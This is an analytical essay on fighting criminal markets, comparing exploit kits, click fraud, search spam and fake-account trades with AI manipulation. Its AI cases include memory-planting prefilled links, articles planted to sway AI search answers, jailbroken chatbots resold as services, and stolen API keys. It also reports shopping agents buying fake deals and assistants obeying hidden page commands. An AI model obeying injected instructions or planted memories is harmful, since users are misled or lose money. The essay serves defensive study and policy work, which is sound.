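Browsers were also getting safer. Flash flaws had sustained the kits for years, but companies were patching them faster. On average, companies took 308 days to patch 80% of known Flash flaws in 2014, 144 days in 2015 and 62 days in 2016, according to data that Cisco cites from the security firm Qualys. Browsers and operating systems increasingly updated themselves, which protected people who would never have installed a patch themselves.

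Neutrino's rent doubled, which suggests that good kits had suddenly become scarce. If safer browsers had been the main reason for the sudden drop in June, each kit would have infected fewer visitors and customers would have been willing to pay less. Losing Angler probably accounts for much of the disruption that month, but it is a poor explanation for a decline that was still going on in 2018.

The different aftermaths of the arrests also fit this account. When police arrested Fedotov, kit developers still had plenty of flaws to use, especially in Java, another browser plug-in. As Java's security improved, they could turn to Microsoft's Silverlight or to Flash. After Angler disappeared, developers apparently had no equally easy target, and in mid-2017 Cisco saw nobody taking advantage of the opening. Cisco had "little doubt" that the market would revive, but by early 2018 it had shrunk further.

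Two arrests are a small sample, but the economics support the same conclusion. Doubling the rent drives out customers with little traffic, while a large enough fall in the infection rate makes every kit unprofitable.

Victims benefited less than the fall in exploit-kit traffic suggests, because criminals had other methods. Cisco saw them turning back to email, often with documents that infected a computer only if the recipient followed instructions. Necurs, a huge network of infected computers that sent malicious email, went quiet around the same time as Angler but returned about three weeks later. By early 2018, about 95% of the web-based attacks Proofpoint observed relied on trickery instead of an exploit kit. Attacks that need the victim's help may succeed less often, so the shift was probably still an improvement.

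Even a short gap can be useful. Biasini's team estimated that Angler's users made about $60 million a year from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A month without Angler would therefore have cost them up to $5 million, minus whatever they earned by other means, which nobody measured. The traffic figures come from security companies, which mostly see attacks on their own customers.

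### Three kinds of AI tool

Removing a tool hurts its users most when they still need its developer after obtaining it. Blackhole's customers did, because old exploits stopped working as people updated their browsers. Tools for manipulating AI assistants vary a lot in how much their users continue to depend on the developer.

A free package such as *citemet* needs hardly any maintenance. Its registry could delete it, but anyone with a copy could republish it the same day, and buttons already on websites would keep working. Website owners who only want an honest summary button would have to find another package. Deletion might still discourage some users, since the companies Microsoft found were ordinary businesses that may not want to use something a registry has banned. Deletion would not affect copied text, such as the 54 templates behind most hidden commands, because it has no central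 distributor.

An unrestricted chatbot that relies on jailbreaking commercial models is more like Blackhole, because its seller has to keep finding new weaknesses as the model's provider fixes old ones. Most customers presumably can't do that themselves. Police could arrest the operator, or the hosting company and model provider could cut off the service. A copy of the website might appear within days, but a copy that worked as well could take weeks or months if the operator was unusually skilled. Few innocent people would suffer. But customers can already switch to rival services or open models, just as Angler's customers could switch to Neutrino.

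Some other commercial services have many honest customers. For example, companies also use subscriptions that track brand mentions to find out whether assistants are giving their customers wrong information. Closing such a service would mostly hurt honest customers.

Gateway software is the hardest case for removal. Most of the resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified run software from one open-source family. A code-hosting site could delete the project, but each reseller would still have a working copy on its own server, and other programmers could publish a new version within hours and maintain it. Companies that use the software lawfully would have to decide whether to trust that version or go without security fixes, while resellers would probably adopt it with less hesitation. Thomas and colleagues recommend attacking services that have "no credible non-criminal applications", which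 excludes gateways because they have lawful uses.

Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) describes an analysis of 18 exploits used in the top 20 exploit kits. The crucial code in all 18 came from published security research or from an earlier espionage attack. Banning publication might have made exploits harder to obtain, but defenders needed the same research to understand and fix the flaws. Published tests of prompt injection present the same trade-off, because a test that helps a developer find a weakness in an assistant can also help a seller exploit it.

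### Changing the links instead

A defender can also disable the product feature a tool depends on, much as safer browsers closed off the flaws that exploit kits used. Memory-planting buttons depend on links with a request already filled in. Microsoft observed cases where the request ran as soon as the user clicked.

The button's text reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. This bypasses an important defence against prompt injection, which is to separate the user's instructions from outside material. An assistant that reliably ignores commands on web pages may still obey one that arrives through a link. Microsoft also filters out known manipulative patterns and lets users inspect stored memories. Some manipulations have stopped working on Copilot, but Microsoft doesn't attribute this to any change to the links.

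A provider has several options, with different costs for users:

| Change | Likely effect on planted memories | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the request but wait for the user to send it | Gives users a chance to notice the instruction, though many won't read it | One extra click |
| Ask permission before saving any memory | Stops entries that users notice and reject | Time, especially for people who save memories often |
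| Save nothing from a request that came through a link | Blocks the button's main purpose | Links that set up a preference on purpose, such as a team's house style |
| Reject links with phrases typical of memory planting | Stops copied text until sellers reword it | Some harmless links that contain the same phrases |
| Record which link or page each memory came from | Helps users find and delete planted entries later | Some privacy, since the record shows what they clicked |
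| Stop accepting filled-in requests altogether | Ends this method | Honest summary buttons, bookmarks and browser shortcuts |

Refusing to save memories from these links looks like the best tradeoff. A website could still offer a one-click summary, but it couldn't use the click to influence later conversations. Permission requests are less dependable because people get used to approving them. Thomas and colleagues note that users regularly clicked through browser security warnings. Before removing the links, a provider could check its records to see how many people use them for ordinary questions.

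Assistant providers can also act faster than the companies that took two months to patch most Flash flaws. A provider can change how its links work in one release, without waiting for competitors. If one of the eight assistants that *citemet* supports stopped saving memories from links, that assistant's users would be protected, though the buttons might still work on the other seven.

Sellers could still put the instruction in a web page or document, or persuade people to paste it into the assistant. Pasting takes more effort than clicking a button. Khodayari and colleagues found that the models they tested rarely obeyed hidden commands in web pages, but they did not test whether such commands could plant memories. Some businesses might instead hire a GEO agency, whose articles don't depend on these links, but a business that used a free button may not be willing to spend thousands of yuan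 on a campaign.

### Dependence on one supplier

Thomas and colleagues argue that buying from specialists makes criminals vulnerable, because losing one supplier can bring down the whole operation. The trade in fake antivirus software, for example, took in about $130 million between 2008 and 2010 by frightening people into paying to remove viruses they didn't have. It ended abruptly in 2011, after police, banks and researchers froze its payments and broke up a network of infected computers that spread the software. But within a year or two, ransomware had replaced it as a way to make money from infected computers.

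Other cases in the same paper count against the argument. After defenders took down MegaD, a network of infected computers that sent spam, it recovered within a month because its operators could buy access to newly infected machines. Twitter disabled several million fake accounts before merchants could sell them, but the merchants had new ones for sale within two weeks. New exploit kits replaced Blackhole. In each case, criminals depended on something they could buy elsewhere or make again. Thomas and colleagues also concede that nobody knew how widely criminals used these markets.

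A gang that runs everything itself depends on fewer suppliers, but one police operation can stop all of it, including the services it rents to others. Kaspersky Lab describes Lurk as a closed group that tried to control its own infrastructure instead of outsourcing it. Biasini found that one registration account owned web domains connected to Lurk, Angler and Necurs, which suggests but doesn't prove that a single group was behind much of the trade.

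As in the spam trade, the damage done by removing a supplier depends on how easily its customers can replace it. Someone selling an unrestricted chatbot built on a jailbroken commercial model can switch to another company's model or to an open one. But planting memories in ChatGPT through prefilled links leaves an attacker with no alternative supplier, because only OpenAI decides what those links can do.

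## Reducing what manipulation earns: click fraud and search spam

A GEO agency's articles don't depend on prefilled links or any other single feature, so a provider can't stop them by changing one feature. But it can make the articles less valuable to the clients who pay for them. Ad networks and search engines have tried a similar approach against the older trades of click fraud and search spam.

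### Who earns money from a false click

When someone clicks on a search advertisement, the advertiser pays the search engine. If the advertisement appeared on the website of another company (the publisher), the search engine typically keeps 30% of the payment and gives the publisher 70%. A publisher that fakes clicks on the advertisements it shows therefore typically gets 70 cents of every dollar the advertiser spends on the fake clicks.

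The search engine gets the other 30 cents unless it catches the fraud. Strict checks reduce its revenue immediately, while lax checks reduce it later, when disappointed advertisers lower their bids.

The source of a click is often hidden because publishers may pass advertisements on to smaller publishers, which may do the same, and each takes a share. Pearce, Dave and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*, found chains as long as 13 web domains. A middleman can mix false clicks with real ones. Every company in the chain earns more as a result, so Pearce and colleagues doubt that middlemen would enforce a rule requiring publishers to name their sources.

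Search engines have a partial remedy called smart pricing, which lowers the price of a publisher's clicks when few of them lead to sales. Suppose a click normally costs $1, and two publishers each send an advertiser 100 real visitors, 10 of whom buy something. One publisher adds 100 false clicks. Its clicks now lead to sales half as often, so their price falls to 50 cents. The advertiser pays $100 for its 200 clicks, the same as it pays the honest publisher for 100, so the false clicks earn nothing. Real pricing is less exact, but it can still reduce the profit from fraud without the search engine having to identify which clicks are false.

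### The ZeroAccess botnet

ZeroAccess was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled. It included about 1.9 million machines in August 2013. An earlier version had spread partly through the Blackhole exploit kit. One part of its software opened web pages in a hidden window and clicked on the ads. Another waited until the computer's owner clicked on a search result, then sent them to an advertiser's site instead. The second method was harder to detect because it sent advertisers real people, some of whom might buy something.

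On 5 December 2013, Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that told computers infected with ZeroAccess what to click. Pearce and colleagues had nine days of click records from a large ad network, covering the days before and just after the seizure. They looked for sellers of traffic whose clicks collapsed when the seizure happened and came from parts of the internet with many infected machines. They needed both signs because clicks also stop when an advertiser's budget runs out. They identified 54 sellers whose traffic came mainly from ZeroAccess.

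Those 54 sellers produced more than 100,000 clicks a day. Pearce and colleagues doubled that figure to allow for fraud they couldn't attribute with confidence, then multiplied it by five because only about a fifth of a sample of the botnet's clicks had passed through this ad network. They estimated a million false clicks a day, costing advertisers about $100,000 a day at 10 cents each. The initial click count is solid, but both multipliers are rough, and they call the total a best guess. They couldn't tell how much of the money reached the botnet's owners.

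Smart pricing reduced the fraudsters' income. Clicks from the 54 sellers led to sales less often than usual, sometimes only a third as often, so the ad network discounted them. Advertisers still paid 10 to 30 cents per click after the discount, which was evidently enough to keep the business going.

At first, the seizure stopped the fraud only briefly. Infected computers could still pass software to one another, and within hours the operators used this to distribute the addresses of new servers. The next day, for unknown reasons, they halted all click fraud and sent out software containing the words "WHITE FLAG". They resumed click fraud on 21 March 2014, but without hijacking searches. If the estimate of losses is right, the three-and-a-half-month pause saved advertisers roughly $10 million, minus whatever other fraudsters took instead. According to a news story carried by Vulners, the botnet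 later returned to click fraud after another break, but its operators had not tried to infect more computers.

### Imaginary ad space

A fraudster can also sell advertising space that doesn't exist. Advertisers buy much of their space in automated auctions, where the seller states which website will show the advertisement. For years buyers had no easy way to check this, so a fraudster could offer space on a famous newspaper's site, load the advertisement on an empty page instead, and use infected computers to generate fake views.

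An operation called 3ve did this on a large scale. In November 2018, American prosecutors announced charges against eight people over 3ve and an earlier scheme. The prosecutors said 3ve used more than 1.7 million infected computers and cost businesses over $29 million.

The advertising industry had introduced a standard called ads.txt the year before. A publisher posts a short public file on its website that lists the companies allowed to sell its ad space, and buyers check the file before bidding. If a newspaper lists three sellers, a buyer can reject a fourth that offers the newspaper's space. A fraudster can't change the list without breaking into the newspaper's website, and the check takes the buyer almost no effort.

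The standard helps only if buyers refuse unlisted sellers. It also doesn't stop fraudsters from listing themselves as sellers on sites they own and using infected computers to visit those sites. Ads.txt made it harder to pass off ad space as another site's, but it didn't end ad fraud. 3ve was still running more than a year after the standard appeared.

A file like ads.txt might help AI assistants with a few questions. A company could list its official accounts and basic facts, and an assistant could use the list to reject a rival's false claim about where the company is based. But ads.txt works because a newspaper has the authority to decide who sells its ad space, and a company has no such authority over whether its blood-pressure monitor is the best.

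### Counterfeit handbags in search results

Search spam is closer to what GEO agencies do. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) studied sellers of counterfeit luxury goods, who might spend $20 to make a handbag and sell it for $250. The sellers hacked ordinary websites or set up their own, and filled them with popular search terms. These sites showed Google a page about cheap handbags, but showed a counterfeit shop to shoppers who clicked on the search result.

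From November 2013 to July 2014, Wang and colleagues checked the top 100 Google results every day for 1,600 search terms related to 16 brands or types of goods. They found 2.7 million results leading to 7,484 shops, and traced more than half of the results to 52 campaigns. They also began 1,408 orders at 290 shops and stopped before paying. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so the difference between two test order numbers showed roughly how many orders other customers had started in between. This overstates sales because some of those customers would also have left without paying.

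Google could push these results down the rankings or label them as hacked, and brand owners could ask a court to seize a shop's web address.

| Intervention | Coverage | Time before it took effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower search ranking | Not measured | Not measured | Orders tended to fall when a campaign's results became less visible |
| "Hacked" label | 2.5% of the spam results | 13–32 days on average | No clear effect on most campaigns |
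| Seizure of a shop's address | 3.9% of the shops | 48–68 days on average | 187 of 290 seized shops redirected customers to a new address, on average within 7 to 15 days |

The evidence that demoting search results reduces orders is correlational. The clearest case is a campaign that Wang and colleagues call KEY, whose orders fell in December 2013 soon after most of its results dropped out of the top 100. Google may have demoted them, or the campaign may have stopped working on its rankings. Google had also labelled half of the results that remained, which could have contributed to the fall in orders. A second campaign had hardly any results in the top 10 during March 2014 but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders held steady, so demoting results from the top 10 but not the top 100 may have little effect.

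The labels covered so few results partly because Google applied them only to a site's home page, and the spam was usually on other pages. Labelling every page of a hacked site would have covered about 50% more results, but still less than 4% of the total.

Brand owners seized almost 40,000 web addresses in about two years and still missed most of the shops. The legal process cost 50 to 100 times as much as a new address. One seller of fake Chanel bags had already moved to a second address by the time a court seized the first. The seizure also left the search results in place, so the seller only had to redirect them to the new address.

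Demoting a shop in search results takes away its visitors. The Chanel shop made about one sale for every 151 visits, so it lost six or seven sales for every 1,000 shoppers that Google kept away. But sellers could get a new site to rank in as little as a day, so a search engine has to keep demoting new sites. Search engines had apparently not been trying very hard. Wang, Savage and Voelker had infiltrated an influential search-spam botnet and reported in *Juice* that it was small and changed little over time, which suggests that defenders had seldom forced it to rebuild.

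### What a planted article achieves

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment with an invented concept that Southern reported. In April 2026, the researchers published 27 articles on nine websites where the public can post. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on a subject people already discuss. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers that the researchers could look for later. Then, for a week, they asked ten AI search tools, four English-language and six Chinese, five questions a day about each topic.

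| Planted topic | Tools that cited it within a week | Later answers that cited it | Later answers that repeated its distinctive claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages overstate the articles' success because they exclude tools that never cited the article and days before the first citation. Across all the tools and the whole week, fewer than 2% of answers about the product repeated its distinctive claims. A seller's client would be paying for something like the product article. An answer can also cite an article without recommending what it promotes. Ray (2026) argues in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google appears to have separated the sources it cites from the companies it recommends, so a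 firm that ranks itself first may be helping its rivals.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including products, places and food. For nine of the ten, assistants cited a planted article or repeated one of its claims at least once, and 32.4% of all 2,100 answers cited a planted article. Invented topics seem to do well because an assistant finds no other sources on them. Results were weaker for an opinion that others had already discussed and for shopping questions, where real products presumably compete, though the researchers can't separate these causes. A removals company in a big city resembles these weaker cases.

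Two less formal tests also used subjects with no competing sources. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a maker of luxury paperweights and spread three false stories about it. Almost every AI tool tested used the false information. Makosiewicz works for a company that sells search-marketing software. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, chatbots described a made-up disease as real even though its supposed studies included thanks to a colleague at the Starship Enterprise.

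Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had put 13 posts on five sites, and within another hour Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, but it shows that a vendor can sometimes deliver what it promises for very little money.

Manipulation can do more harm when an assistant can spend money, because the user may not get a chance to notice a bad recommendation before paying. In a test reported in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models made 6,156 shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it.

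### What a provider can change

The provider decides which websites an assistant relies on. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles and put one of each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers sooner. The best result on a rarely cited site took 20 articles, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week.

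An assistant could therefore give less weight to sites where anyone can post, at least when someone asks what to buy. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of the ten sites each tool cited most. But honest small businesses and customers post there too, and an agency can look for another site that the assistant still weights heavily. An agency that uses a language model can also easily write 20 articles instead of one.

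Publishing more articles brings diminishing returns. When Liu and colleagues published one article about an invented topic, the tools cited it 24 times. When they published 20 about another, the tools cited them 128 times, which works out to an average of only five or six more citations for each article after the first. The comparison is rough because the topics differed, but it suggests that clients who buy thousands of articles a month may be getting little from most of them.

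A provider could also wait before trusting a new page. In the handbag study, Google took two to four weeks to label a hacked site, and the shop could make sales in the meantime. If an assistant ignored pages less than 30 days old when recommending products, the provider would have time to look for a campaign before it earned anything. Checking only the account's age would not be enough, because the $14 vendor used established accounts. Users would wait longer to hear about new products, so the provider might exempt manufacturers' own sites and safety recalls.

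Sellers could respond by publishing a month early, so the delay helps only if the provider uses the time to check. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for near-identical posts on several sites and for accounts that suddenly change subject. Nobody has measured how many campaigns these checks would catch or how many honest posts they would flag. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers* that Google's spam rules now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. The article also describes research from Cornell Tech that shows why the rules are hard to enforce at the source.

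Providers should also check that a cited page still exists. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept when the test ended four days later. If assistants keep using old copies, a publishing site can't undo a campaign's effect by deleting the articles.

To defend against hidden commands, a provider can have one model read a web page without access to the user's memory or money, and pass on only a few facts, such as the price and delivery date. A command on the page might make those facts wrong, but it couldn't make the assistant buy something. Models obeyed hidden commands in at most 8% of runs in Khodayari and colleagues' tests, so this defence would mainly protect against rare but expensive failures, and it would do little about false articles.

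Asking users to confirm every new memory, whether it comes from a link, a document or a web page, limits how long manipulation lasts. If someone asks for buying advice 20 times a year, a planted memory could affect all 20 answers, while a misleading page that leaves no memory affects only the answers that draw on it. As with links, though, people may start approving the requests out of habit.

### Buyers who can't tell whether it works

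If these changes made manipulation less effective, a well-informed client would stop paying for it. Suppose a firm pays an agency $500 a month. Each month 10,000 people ask an assistant a relevant question, and the campaign raises the share of answers naming the firm from 2% to 6%, which adds 400 mentions. If one in 100 of those mentions leads to a sale worth $200 in profit, the firm earns $800 a month, or $300 after the agency's fee. If the assistant's provider halves the campaign's effect, the firm earns $400, which is $100 less than the fee.

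The firm probably won't notice the difference between two extra sales a month and four. If it normally makes 100 sales a month, chance alone will typically move that number up or down by about 10. Telling even four extra sales from none with reasonable confidence would take about 50 months of figures from before the campaign and 50 from after it started. Few clients will wait that long, and the agency can keep sending them screenshots in the meantime.

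A client may also have good reason to pay for a campaign that probably won't work. If the client thinks the campaign has a one-in-three chance of bringing in $2,000 a month, the expected return is $667 a month, so paying $500 looks reasonable. An agency can keep selling such campaigns to new clients after the old ones give up.

Advertisers are better placed than GEO clients because an ad network can connect a click to a later sale, which smart pricing depends on. GEO clients usually have no comparable way to trace sales.

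Independent measurement may also be getting harder. *Semrush confirms 'poisoned' Google results are impacting SEO tools* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that companies selling search-ranking data have seen inaccurate Google rankings since September. If the same happened to tools that track assistants' answers, agencies would find it harder to learn which articles influence those answers, but clients would lose one of the few ways to check on their agency.

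A provider that makes manipulation less effective protects its users even if agencies earn as much as before. It should judge its success by testing its assistant's answers rather than by tracking agencies' sales, which could stay high for years. Agencies might even publish more articles to make up for weaker results, which would leave more junk on the web for everyone else.

Reducing demand would require showing buyers what they are getting. A consumer organisation could buy campaigns for harmless invented products and measure the results, much as Liu and colleagues did with their $14 purchase. It would need to include products with real competitors, or the agencies would look more effective than they are. Naming the agencies would warn customers about those that failed but advertise those that succeeded, so it might be better to publish only the average result.

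### When assistants carry advertising

A provider that sells advertisements in its assistant has a stronger reason to fight this trade. A company that can get into the assistant's answers for $14 has less need to buy an advertisement, so the provider may lose a sale each time a GEO campaign succeeds. The provider also gets nothing from an agency's fee, whereas the ad network in click fraud took a share of the proceeds.

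Advertising could lead to click fraud, depending on who gets the money. If the provider shows advertisements only in its own app, no outside publisher is paid, and the main reason to fake clicks is to waste a competitor's budget. If it also places advertisements in other companies' apps and shares the revenue, those companies can profit from fake clicks, and the provider will also keep a share of the money.

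Some providers also own the websites that agencies use. Liu and colleagues found that 25.9% of Doubao's citations came from sites owned by ByteDance, its parent company. That was about 13 times the share for the other tools. Baidu's assistant showed a similar pattern. This may only mean that a company can search its own sites more easily. But ByteDance probably earns advertising revenue when people visit its sites, so it could lose money by giving those sites less weight.

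But a company that owns both the assistant and the website can investigate more thoroughly than most. It can see which accounts posted an article, remove the article and stop the assistant from citing it without another company's help.

How a provider is paid also affects its incentive to prevent fake deals. A provider that charges for each click gets paid even if the customer regrets the purchase, but one that takes a commission on sales and returns it when a customer gets a refund would lose money on fake deals.

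## Making accounts and stolen keys harder to resell

Customers of an access reseller notice at once when the product stops working, unlike customers of a GEO agency. The reseller therefore needs a steady supply of working accounts and keys, which a provider can try to make more expensive. Twitter and Google tried this against merchants who sold fake accounts in bulk. In both cases, researchers bought accounts from the merchants to see the effect.

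### Buying Twitter accounts by the thousand

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. Krebs on Security (2013) reports that the accounts cost just over $5,000 in total. The median price per account was four cents, and the merchants filled 70% of the orders within a day.

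Twitter's defences at the time mostly caught accounts that were already sending spam. The merchants kept new accounts idle for a median of 31 days before selling them, and Twitter eventually caught only 8% of the idle accounts the researchers bought.

The researchers used prices to estimate what each sign-up obstacle cost the merchants. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for accounts without one. Merchants failed 92% of the sign-ups where Twitter showed a CAPTCHA, but they kept trying. Accounts on sites that asked for a phone number, which Twitter didn't, cost up to 150 times as much as Twitter accounts.

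The researchers also used the purchased accounts to build a detector. Each merchant's software generated names and email addresses in a fixed pattern, skipped steps that real people usually take after joining, and filled in the sign-up form at a characteristic speed. The researchers searched a year of Twitter sign-ups for these signs and found several million suspect accounts. The detector recognised 95% of the accounts they had bought. After Twitter suspended the suspects, 0.08% of them appealed, and Twitter judged 93% of those appeals fraudulent. At those rates, there were fewer than 60 honest users per million suspensions, not counting any who did not appeal.

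Immediately afterwards, the researchers bought 14,067 more accounts from ten merchants and found that Twitter had already suspended 90% of them. Two weeks later, it had suspended only 54% of a new batch, because the merchants had created fresh accounts.

The merchants hardly changed their prices during this time, so a defender watching only the price list would have thought the suspensions had failed. But if a buyer pays four cents an account and 90% of the accounts are dead, each working account costs 40 cents. By the same calculation, a working account cost about nine cents two weeks later, still twice the old price. (Some merchants replaced dead accounts, which would have reduced the cost once they had new stock.)

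Thomas and colleagues designed the detector to search earlier sign-ups and didn't expect it to stay accurate once merchants adapted. A permanent version would need regular test purchases to keep up with them. At the researchers' rate of spending, these purchases would cost about $500 a month plus staff time.

### The price of a phone-verified Google account

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) reports a similar study of Google accounts that merchants had verified by phone. The researchers bought 4,695 accounts and examined 300,000 others that Google had disabled for abuse. Merchants charged $85 to $500 per thousand, according to the study's slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues). Google disabled 68% of the first batch within a month.

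During the study, the market price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30% to 40%. Merchants had found a supply of free internet phone numbers, which cut the cost of a number to roughly that of solving a CAPTCHA. Between October and January, 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled had been verified with these numbers. In January, Google blocked some internet numbers and allowed others to verify only one account each, and prices returned to their earlier level. In a second batch of accounts that the researchers bought in April, one internet phone company supplied 12% of the numbers, down from 80%, though merchants had started using some services that the researchers hadn't seen before.

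Google couldn't block every phone company that merchants used, because about 98% of the people verifying accounts through the Indian companies they used heavily were honest. Google instead limited some of these companies' numbers to one account each, which mainly inconvenienced families and others who shared a phone.

The market price can indicate how well a defence works because merchants in a crowded market can't charge much more than their costs without losing customers. The price therefore roughly follows the cost of getting past the defence, including costs the defender can't see. Google could have learned from the falling price that something was wrong before it knew about the free phone numbers.

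Prices are an unreliable measure of defences when demand changes. The University of Cambridge publishes an index of what it costs to verify fake accounts by text message. Prices for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts appear to jump in countries about to hold national elections, probably because more people want fake accounts, not because the checks have improved. The doubling of stolen AI account prices in 2026 could likewise reflect higher demand rather than better defences. Prices could also fall without defences getting weaker, for example if buyers switch to open models.

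### Controls on new accounts

AI providers and their customers have six main ways to make accounts and keys harder to resell. The first three deal with accounts that resellers open themselves, and the last three with keys they steal.

| Control | Who pays | Seller's cost that rises | Honest users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks at sign-up | The provider, for each check | A verified identity for each account | People without an accepted phone or document |
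| Limits on new accounts | The provider, through slower growth | The number of accounts needed | New companies that suddenly get busy |
| Detecting many users behind one account | The provider, for analysts and appeals | Replacing banned accounts | Universities, companies and apps that share an account |
| Spending caps | The customer, for setting them, and the provider, for enforcing them | The number of stolen keys needed | Companies with a genuine surge in use |
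| Scanning public code for keys | The code-hosting site and the provider | Obtaining keys by theft instead of searching | Developers whose software stops when a key is cancelled |
| Fast revocation | The provider's and customer's security staff | Replacing keys and compensating buyers | Customers whose own software uses the key |

The cost of an identity check to a seller depends heavily on the kind of check. In the Cambridge data, verifying an account by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. For a reseller who earns $5 to $10 from the free credit on each new account, a $0.26 check hardly matters, but a $4.93 check takes between about half and nearly all of that income. A reseller would choose a British number, so a provider gains little from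 checks that are strict in only some countries.

Identity checks also create work for specialists who get past them. In the internet phone trade, Commsrisk describes resellers who charge scammers extra for accounts that have already passed the checks. The checks still help the defender if the extra charge makes some scams unprofitable.

Text-message checks can be expensive for the provider as well. Okta's *Wide-scale, opportunistic SMS pumping attacks target customer sign-up pages* describes attackers who make sign-up pages send many texts to expensive foreign numbers. A provider could keep sign-up simple and run a stricter check only before it grants free credit. Customers who pay from the start would avoid the check, while the reseller would have to pass it for every account.

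Usage limits on new accounts multiply the effect of identity checks. Suppose a reseller needs $100,000 worth of model use a month. If each new account is limited to $1,000 of use, the reseller needs 100 accounts. A $100 limit raises that to 1,000. With accounts at 26 cents each, the tighter limit adds only $234 to the reseller's costs, but if identity checks raise the price to $5, it adds $4,500.

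A limit that depends only on an account's age is weak because merchants can open accounts early and wait. They did this on Twitter, where one merchant's accounts were nearly a year old when researchers bought them. A provider could instead raise the limit as the customer pays its bills, a process that resellers can't speed up by stockpiling accounts. A start-up that attracts thousands of users in its first week would need a way to ask for an exception.

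Shared accounts are harder to detect because a reseller's pool and a university's account may look much the same in a provider's records. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a reseller, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags one in 1,000 honest accounts. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 950 belonging to resellers and 999 belonging to honest customers. Thomas and colleagues recommended that Twitter ask doubtful accounts for further confirmation, such as a phone check, instead of closing them. These checks are easy for a university with one account but much more work for a reseller who has to complete them for hundreds.

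A provider could also identify accounts more directly by buying from resellers, as the Twitter researchers did. It would send distinctive requests through the reseller's gateway and check its own records for the accounts that carried them. If the gateway spread requests at random over 100 accounts, 200 requests would expose about 87 of them (100 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) ≈ 87). The reseller could protect the pool by tying each customer to one account, but then every ban would cut off a customer, which pooling is meant to prevent. This method finds nothing if the reseller secretly answers with another company's model.

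### A million-dollar bill

None of these checks stops a thief who uses a real customer's key, since the customer has already passed them. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes what such a theft can cost. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated several cases that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) quotes the report's findings that charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves.

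One theft supplied a reseller that charged about $60 a month for "unlimited" access to leading models. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. That is about what 16,000 of the reseller's customers would pay in a month.

The million-dollar bill is good evidence that stolen keys were at least part of this reseller's supply. Google's researchers think the reseller can make a profit only by using stolen keys, because a comparable official subscription costs $100 to $250. The price alone doesn't prove that, since a reseller might also share one subscription among several light users or rely on free credit.

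The figures are the worst cases among incidents serious enough for a company to call in investigators, so they are weak evidence about the typical theft. They do suggest that large losses are no longer only theoretical. In 2024, according to CyberInsider, the security company Sysdig estimated that stolen access to the best models could cost a victim over $100,000 a day. The busiest day Sysdig recorded had about 85,000 requests, a sixth as many as the thief in Mandiant's case made in one working day.

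### Controls on stolen keys

A daily spending cap of $5,000 would have greatly reduced that victim's losses, because the thief, at $2,000 a minute, would have reached it in two and a half minutes. The reseller would then have needed about 200 keys with that cap to get the same amount of use. But the provider has to enforce the cap as requests arrive, because a warning email the next morning would have come after the thief had finished.

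Companies also need caps on services they don't use. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several incidents the thieves had switched on AI services that the victim had never activated. A default limit of zero would protect such a company without affecting its work, but only if the thief can't use the stolen login to raise the limit. Google's researchers recommend separate quotas for each model and keys that work only for particular models and uses.

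Unlike software that looks for unusual activity, fixed caps also don't require anyone to judge whether a sudden rise in computing use is normal. John Hultquist, the Google analyst, told the Financial Times that a company that has just introduced AI may think such a rise is normal, which can help an attacker go unnoticed. But a cap may also stop a shop's customer-service assistant from working on the busiest day of the year.

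Scanning public code is probably the cheapest of the six controls. Programmers sometimes accidentally publish keys with their software, and thieves search for them. A code-hosting site can run the same search and alert the provider, which cancels the key. The scanner has to be quick, because thieves can automate their searches too. Markovic describes a group that collected keys from public code and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alarms.

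Scanning can't find keys that were never public. SecurityBrief US reports that some infostealers now look for the settings files of coding assistants, which may contain unprotected keys. Mandiant found that thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud login. Better scanning would therefore make some thieves buy keys or break into companies, which takes more money or effort than searching, but it wouldn't end the supply of stolen keys.

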